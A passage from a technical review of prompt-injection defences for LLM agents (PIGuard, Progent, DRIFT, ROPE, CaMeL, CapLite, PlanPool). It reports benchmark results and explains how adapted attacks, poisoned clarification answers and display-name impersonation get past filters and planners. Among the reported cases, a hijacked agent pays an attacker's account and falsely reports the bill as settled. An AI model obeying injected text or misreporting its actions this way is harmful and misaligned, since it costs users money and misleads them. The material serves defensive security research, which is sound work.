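PIGuard is a small classifier that looks for injected instructions. In this test it checked each sentence of a tool's output and deleted the ones it flagged. It stopped every standard attack at every grade, but with GPT-4o-mini the adapted attack succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. The adapted attack also succeeded more often in action-open cases than in fully specified ones against ProtectAI and DataFilter, which also clean up tool outputs.

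Ma and colleagues explain that when a user lets a document decide what the agent should do, an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction. A filter that searches for instructions then has little to find. The problem also occurs with requests that aren't action-open. In one run, the user asked for a particular bill to be paid, and the agent protected by PIGuard paid the attacker's account and reported the bill as settled.

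The pattern was weaker with models that are harder to hijack. Against Gemini behind PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded in 12.5% of action-open cases and about 4% of the rest. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, it succeeded in seven of the 389 cases, none of them action-open. When so few attacks succeed, the results give little evidence either way about the effect of wording.

### Permission to read and nothing else

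With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, attack success against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% at every grade, under both attacks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an exception among the other models, the adapted attack got past Progent in 5 of the 24 action-open cases (20.8%).

Ma and colleagues attribute the low rates for Progent and DRIFT to the permissions or plans these systems derive from an open request. Given "do all the tasks on my to-do list", a model that hasn't read the list often permits, or plans, only tools that read data. An injected payment is then outside the permissions, however the injection is worded.

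*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works through a request of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. A language model uses the request and the tool definitions to write a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. The first policy permits only a search for Alice's email. Ordinary code then blocks any call that no rule allows.

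This first policy is effectively a reference plan. In Progent's own tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% with no later changes to the policy.

Alice's email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The first policy forbids that, so Progent lets a model propose a new policy after reading the tool's output. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

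A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must allow nothing that the old one didn't. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions, checks this. Permission to post on Slack fails the test and needs approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, a rule that restricts posts to that name passes.

The solver can detect that a policy has grown, but whoever approves the update must judge whether the growth is legitimate. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, and attack success was 1.0% even when Shi and colleagues approved everything automatically. That was lower than with the fixed first policy, presumably because most updates tightened the rules. AgentDojo is a mild test of approval, though, because its tasks seldom need new permissions. Approving everything was much more dangerous on *Trident*'s tasks, which often do.

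ROPE restricts where sensitive arguments can come from, but the agent may call any tool in any order. It doesn't check read-only calls, except those that open a web page, because the address can carry private data.

### Protection or refusal

If the user wants the agent to carry out the instructions in an email, allowing it only to read the email would block both the attacker's action and the genuine one. Measured by attack success rate, this is a complete success for the defence, so only the utility figures can show that the agent refused the genuine action.

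AgentDojo's overall utility figures can't show whether a defence completes action-open tasks. Only four of the 57 tasks are action-open, so a defence that failed all four and handled the rest as before would lose at most 7 percentage points of clean utility. On the three models above, Progent lost between 3.5 and 7 points and ROPE at most 7, which could happen even if neither ever completed an action-open task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash the losses were larger, at about 11 points for Progent and about 16 for ROPE.

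DRIFT lowered clean utility by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Four tasks can't account for losses that large, so DRIFT must also have lowered performance on more precise requests. With Gemini, clean utility unexpectedly rose by 3.5 points. CaMeL had the largest loss on four of the five models, between 30 and 51 points, and let through at most 1.8% of attacks.

AgentDyn is a better place to look, because a fifth of its tasks are action-open. These are AutoDojo's results there with GPT-4o-mini:

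| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 60 | 59.1% |
| Progent | 4 of 60 | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 11 of 60 | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 26 of 60 | 2.9% |

Progent's result here comes mostly from blocking calls, yet some attacks still get through. One possible reason is that an attacker may need only one or two permitted calls, whereas a seven-step task can fail if Progent blocks any step.

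In one run in the ROPE paper, DRIFT causes an action-open task to fail even though there is no attack. The user asks the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a GitHub repository. DRIFT blocks the agent from copying the repository because that step isn't in the plan it made from the request. ROPE completes the same task.

ROPE's advantage was clearest on parameter-open requests. Averaged over four models on AgentDyn, it completed 44.2% of them without an attack, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT, and 0.6% of standard attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues also replaced ROPE's task-specific rules with fixed ones, using GPT-4o-mini:

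| Rule for sensitive arguments | Clean utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0% |
| Any value found in the environment will do | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| ROPE chooses rules to suit the request | 36.7% | 0.3% |

The first rule treats every request as fully specified, and the second treats every one as action-open. ROPE matched the loose rule's utility and came close to the strict rule's security. So a system can keep attack success low without refusing the work, provided that the user names a source and the system can verify it. ROPE's developers ran both sets of tests, so an independent test would be useful.

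Where no such source exists, ROPE refuses as well. In 96 of its failed clean runs across both benchmarks, ROPE had blocked a call. In 83 of those, the genuine value appeared only in content that an outsider could have written. In one, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The agent finds the bill and tries to pay the account printed on it, but ROPE blocks the payment because the account number appears nowhere else. The same rule would block a forged account number, as intended, but here it leaves the user's electricity bill unpaid.

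### What adaptation did to DRIFT

The adapted attack raised DRIFT's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini, from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini and from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues explain that DRIFT relies on a language model's judgement while the agent is running. The attacker can't reach the planner, but can change that judgement by rewording the injection.

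ROPE and CaMeL check where a value came from, and rewording an email doesn't change that. Rewording can still change what the agent attempts, so their attack rates can change slightly. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE's attack rate fell from 6.4% to 4.4% and CaMeL's stayed at zero.

DRIFT's 6.4% is still far below PIGuard's 28.0%, but it is probably too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks against a version of DRIFT with a cheaper judge, but tested them on the version with GPT-4o. DRIFT was also the only defence against which an earlier adaptive attack did better than AutoDojo's. How much adapting the attacks weakens DRIFT also depends heavily on the agent's model. In the ROPE paper's tests on AgentDyn, adaptation raised DRIFT's rate from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B.

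### The suite where the order failed

On AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping tasks, attacks again succeeded more often when the request was less specific. The attack success rate on fully specified tasks was at most 25.4% for GitHub and 15.3% for shopping, with or without a defence. On action-open tasks, it reached 77.8% in both suites.

In the daily-life suite, attack success did not rise consistently as requests became less specific. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, it was above 66% at every grade. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent follows much the same procedure in this suite whatever the user says, so it meets a similar number of injections. For example, one fully specified request asks for a dinner reservation at 5:30 pm and a matching calendar event, but the agent still has to read the restaurant's website.

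If that explanation is right, the grade of a request partly reflects how much untrusted text the agent reads, and precise wording won't protect an undefended agent that has to read that text anyway. The planning defences also did worst in the daily-life suite. With GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks there succeeded in 16.5% of cases against DRIFT and 28.5% against Progent, compared with 5% or less in the other two suites.

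## ASPI tests what happens when the agent asks the user

AutoDojo suggests that attacks succeed more often when a request gives less detail, so the obvious remedy is to ask the user for more. If a user writes "Email the budget to Sam" and has two colleagues called Sam, the agent can ask which one should get it, and the isolated planner can then write a more exact plan. But the answer is new text for the planner to read, and somebody other than the user may have written part of it.

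### What a question can find out

Asking the user a question before the agent reads anything helps only if the user knows the answer. Users know which Sam they mean, which date suits them and which emails they consider urgent. Xiang and colleagues give "urgent" as an example of an ambiguity that even a perfect model couldn't resolve alone. But the amount on an unopened bill exists only in untrusted data, so a user who doesn't know it will have to open the same email and copy the figure.

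The planner could still limit what a false bill achieves by asking the user which saved payee they expect to pay and the most they are willing to spend. Most people can answer both questions without opening the email.

Some facts are available from both the user and untrusted data. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a named shop. The agent could look up the price on the web, but an attacker may have planted a higher one there. A policy that checks only who receives the money would allow the inflated payment. The user may well know the price, or could ask Joe. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its question-writing model not to ask about "data retrievable from tools". This rule saves the user time, but an agent exposed to attackers sometimes has good reason to ask the user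 for something it could look up.

### One missing detail, two places for the attack

*ASPI* (Ambiguous-State Prompt Injection; Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether asking the user for missing information makes agents easier to hijack. The team, led by the AI data company Scale AI, took requests from AgentDojo and deleted one detail that the user has to supply. For example, they removed "rent" from "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month". The agent can use a tool to question the user, who is played by another language model. The team paired these tasks with attackers' goals to make 728 scenarios.

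Each scenario keeps the task, the attacker's goal and the scoring the same while changing where the attacker's instruction appears. In the ordinary test, the request is complete and the instruction is in a tool's output. In the most important of the new tests, the agent asks its question and the instruction arrives in the answer, together with the missing detail. A further test separates the effect of asking from the effect of the answer: the agent asks, but the instruction is in a tool's output as before. These are the attack success rates for all ten models:

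| Model | Complete request, attack in tool output | Agent asked, attack in tool output | Agent asked, attack in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
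| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |

The rate rose sharply for most models, from 1.8% to 34.0% for o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's later models did much better than o3, and Claude Opus 4.7 was no easier to hijack through an answer than through a tool.

The columns don't cover the same scenarios. The first includes all 728, while the other two include only those where the model asked the user, which was between 54% of scenarios for Kimi and 81% for GPT-5.4. Kimi was already easier to hijack in the scenarios where it asked. Tool attacks succeeded in about 16.8% of them when the request was complete, so the rise across the same scenarios is 46.3 percentage points rather than 52.

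The models' failure to ask also suggests that some of the deletions don't make a question necessary. One request about the user's next yoga class became a request about the next class, which the agent might resolve by searching the calendar. But the main result doesn't depend on which scenarios each model asked in. In the 68 scenarios where all ten models asked, attacks through the answer still succeeded more often for every model.

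### The answer matters more than the asking

When the attack moves from a tool's output to an answer, two things change. The agent has just asked a question, and the attacker's text reaches it through a different channel. The middle column of the table lets Sehwag and colleagues split the total change:

total change = (tool attack after asking − tool attack with a complete request) + (answer attack − tool attack after asking)

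The first bracket is the effect of having asked, and the second is the effect of the answer channel. These are the results in percentage points, counting only scenarios where the model asked:

| Model | Total change | Effect of having asked | Effect of the answer channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +31.3 | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +33.3 | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +46.3 | −4.6 | +50.9 |

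Only the two Gemini models became clearly easier to hijack through ordinary tool outputs after asking the user a question. Kimi, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2 became harder to hijack this way. So for most models, the danger comes from how they treat the reply rather than from asking.

Sehwag and colleagues also put the attacker's instruction in a user message sent after the agent's question. o3 carried it out in 47.8% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 58.3%. An agent is supposed to obey its user, so these high rates aren't clearly a fault, but they help explain the difference between the two models. o3 treats an answer from the question tool almost like a message from the user, whereas Opus 4.7 treats it like any other tool output. Opus 4.7 still completed 82.9% of the user's tasks when the answer contained an attack, compared with 84.0% when it didn't, so a model can evidently take the missing detail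 from an answer without obeying everything else in it.

The comparison between channels is flawed, though, because a language model wrote each poisoned answer to fit the agent's question, while the tool-output attacks followed AgentDojo's standard procedure. Some of the answer channel's effect may therefore come from text that fit its context better.

Sehwag and colleagues tried two filtering defences on the Gemini models, and both helped only partly. The first deletes suspicious passages from tool outputs and user messages. For Gemini 3 Flash, it lowered the success rate of attacks through the answer from 35.7% to 27.0%, but the share of harmless tasks the model completed after asking fell from 55.2% to 24.7%. The second removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need. It did better on both measures, lowering attack success to 23.9% and completion of harmless tasks only to 49.2%.

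The second defence chose the tools after the answer arrived, so the attacker's instruction could influence the choice. An isolated planner could choose the tools before the agent asked the question, so no answer could add one. Sehwag and colleagues didn't test such a planner.

### Who can write in the answer

ASPI assumes that an attacker can get text into the answer, and Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. The user might copy from a document that an attacker has altered. The agent might ask its question in a shared chat or by email, where other people can reply. Or software between the user and the agent might assemble the answer from sources that an attacker can reach. Scale AI's *ASPI Benchmark*, the page that accompanies the code, describes the attack more broadly, as needing only a crafted user message. But an attacker who can send messages as the user could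 make the request directly, without waiting for the agent to ask a question.

Most planner designs trust the user, so they don't consider attacks that arrive in the user's answers. An answer typed into the assistant's window by a logged-in user deserves as much trust as the original request, and ASPI gives no reason to think otherwise. Its results apply to answers that arrive through tools, shared chats or email. They show how agents respond when an attacker has tampered with such an answer, but not how often attackers succeed in doing so.

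Software should check who sent an answer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent checked the fixed user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and let the impostor reassign administrative access. The paper suggests including the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions. Having software drop messages from any other ID would be safer still, because the model couldn't then overlook the difference.

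Even a verified user can paste in text from a poisoned document. For many questions, the system can avoid this risk by offering a list of contacts or a calendar instead of a text box, because a choice from a list can't contain an instruction. Dates, times and recipients made up 46% of the details deleted in ASPI. A user who has read something false may still pick the wrong contact.

### What a poisoned answer does to the plan

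In Gong and Deng's notation, the simplest way to give PlanGuard's planner an answer A is to attach it to the user's instruction I, leaving the tool definitions T as they are:

S_ref = P(I + A, T)

The isolation argument is unchanged if the user wrote A, but if an attacker wrote part of A, the attacker's action can end up in the reference set. When the agent later proposes that action, PlanGuard finds an exact match and runs it without consulting the intent verifier. A poisoned answer can therefore do more damage than a poisoned email, because an action injected through the email still has to get past the plan. Dongol's proofs don't cover an untrusted planner.

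The agent is safer if it writes the plan before asking, leaves a blank in it, and lets the answer fill only the blank. For the budget request, the plan would contain one email with the budget attached and the recipient left blank. A poisoned answer could supply the wrong recipient, but it couldn't add a second email or a payment. However, a genuine answer can't change the plan either. If the user replies, "Actually, don't email it, just share the file", the planner has to start again, which is safe only if the system knows the reply came from the user.

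### One question before planning and one after reading

The two requests in this example differ in when the system can ask a useful question.

If a user says "Email the budget to Sam", the planner has to ask a question before it can plan. It knows from the tool definitions that an email needs an address, and the request doesn't give one. It hasn't seen the user's contacts, so it has to ask even if there is only one Sam. Software shows the user the matching contacts, and the user clicks on Sam Patel. The planner then lists one email to Sam Patel's address with the budget attached. If a planted instruction in the budget file later leads the agent to send the budget to an outsider, the recipient won't match the plan.

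Now suppose the question goes to a team chat, and an attacker there replies with Sam Patel's name and an outside address. The planner lists both recipients, and the check approves both.

If a user tells an agent to "pay the bill in the email", the agent needs to ask the user a question after reading the email. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a defence for small language models, can handle such a request. The planner commits to every call that changes something before any tool returns a result, and leaves blanks for values it doesn't know. Ordinary code then lets a payee or an amount through only if the request states it. If a value appears only in a tool's output, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

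For the bill, the plan contains one payment with the account and amount left blank. The system reads the email and asks the user to confirm a payment of $84 to a particular account. An attacker who forged the bill controls the number in that question, but can't add a payment. As in SIEVE's calendar case, the user can detect the forgery only with other evidence, such as a paper bill.

The wording of the question can also mislead the user if the agent writes it after reading the false bill, just as the agent's reasoning can mislead PlanGuard's intent verifier. A fixed template that shows the account, the source and whether the user has paid that account before would give the attacker less influence. The same applies when SIEVE refers a doubtful call to the user.

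In CapLite's tests of 15 open-weight models, Xu and colleagues left every request for confirmation unanswered and counted the task as failed, so the results don't show how well users answer such questions. These requests accounted for 8–12% of failures on harmless tasks. In one of the failed tasks, the name of a chat channel appeared only in a tool's output, and a single confirmation from a simulated user was enough to complete the task.

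No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked runs, but a user who approves a false account number could still cause a loss. On eight of the models, Xu and colleagues also removed the check on values, so that the system could use values from tool outputs without asking the user, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they kept the check but let the planner add calls after reading tool outputs, 53 succeeded. A late question is therefore safer if the answer can supply a missing value but can't change the plan.

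### When to ask

Asking early is also better for getting the task done, at least when the goal is unclear. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the run. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 50% | After 90% |
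|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| An input, such as which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value by the middle of the run, because the agent had already built on a wrong guess. Information about inputs lost value more slowly, though it helped less to begin with. The samples are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

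When the models could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model on another benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, on average about halfway through the run, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway through a run, an agent has usually read a good deal of untrusted data, which can influence what it asks. An isolated planner has to ask before the first tool call, and this timing is good for both security and utility. But it can't foresee every question, so Xiang and colleagues' suggestion of gathering clarifications at the start will work better for preferences than for facts that turn up later.

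### Holding the agent to its questions

An agent may write down the right questions and still not ask them all. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that turn a user's question into a database query. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was told to explore the database, list the questions it needed to ask, and then ask them. On one set of 171 tasks, it planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident that it had enough information and skipped the rest.

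The proposed remedy, PlanPool, keeps the list of questions outside the agent's context. The agent can ask the next question, drop one or add one, but software blocks its final query until the list is empty. With PlanPool, the agent asked 4.2 questions per task and covered 87.5% of the known ambiguities, up from 80.8%. The share of correct queries rose from 79.5% to 81.3% on these tasks but fell from 69.8% to 67.1% on another set. When simply told to ask ten questions, the agent covered 88.9% of the ambiguities, but nearly half of its questions were unimportant or unanswerable.

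These tests didn't include attacks on the agent. PlanPool would also need changes to work with a reference plan. Its agent writes the list of questions after exploring the database, but an isolated planner would have only the request and the tool definitions. The planner would miss some questions, since PlanPool's agent added new ones in 30.4% of the 171 tasks. The agent could still add questions after reading untrusted data, but the answers should only fill blanks in the plan.

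Dropping questions is riskier, because a poisoned document could give an agent a plausible reason to drop the question about whom to pay. PlanPool's agent dropped questions in only 4.7% of tasks, but the software should still accept a deletion only from the user or from a planner that hasn't seen untrusted data.

The software must also identify which actions to hold back. PlanPool has to block only the final query, but an agent that sends emails and makes payments can do harm at any step. Each question would need a link to the calls that depend on it. A plan with blanks already provides many of these links, because CapLite blocks any committed call that still has a blank. If the planner guesses a payee instead of asking, CapLite blocks that call too, because the request doesn't contain the name. But some questions don't correspond to any blank. If the user asks for a summary of urgent emails,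 the agent can search the mailbox and write the summary without asking what counts as urgent.
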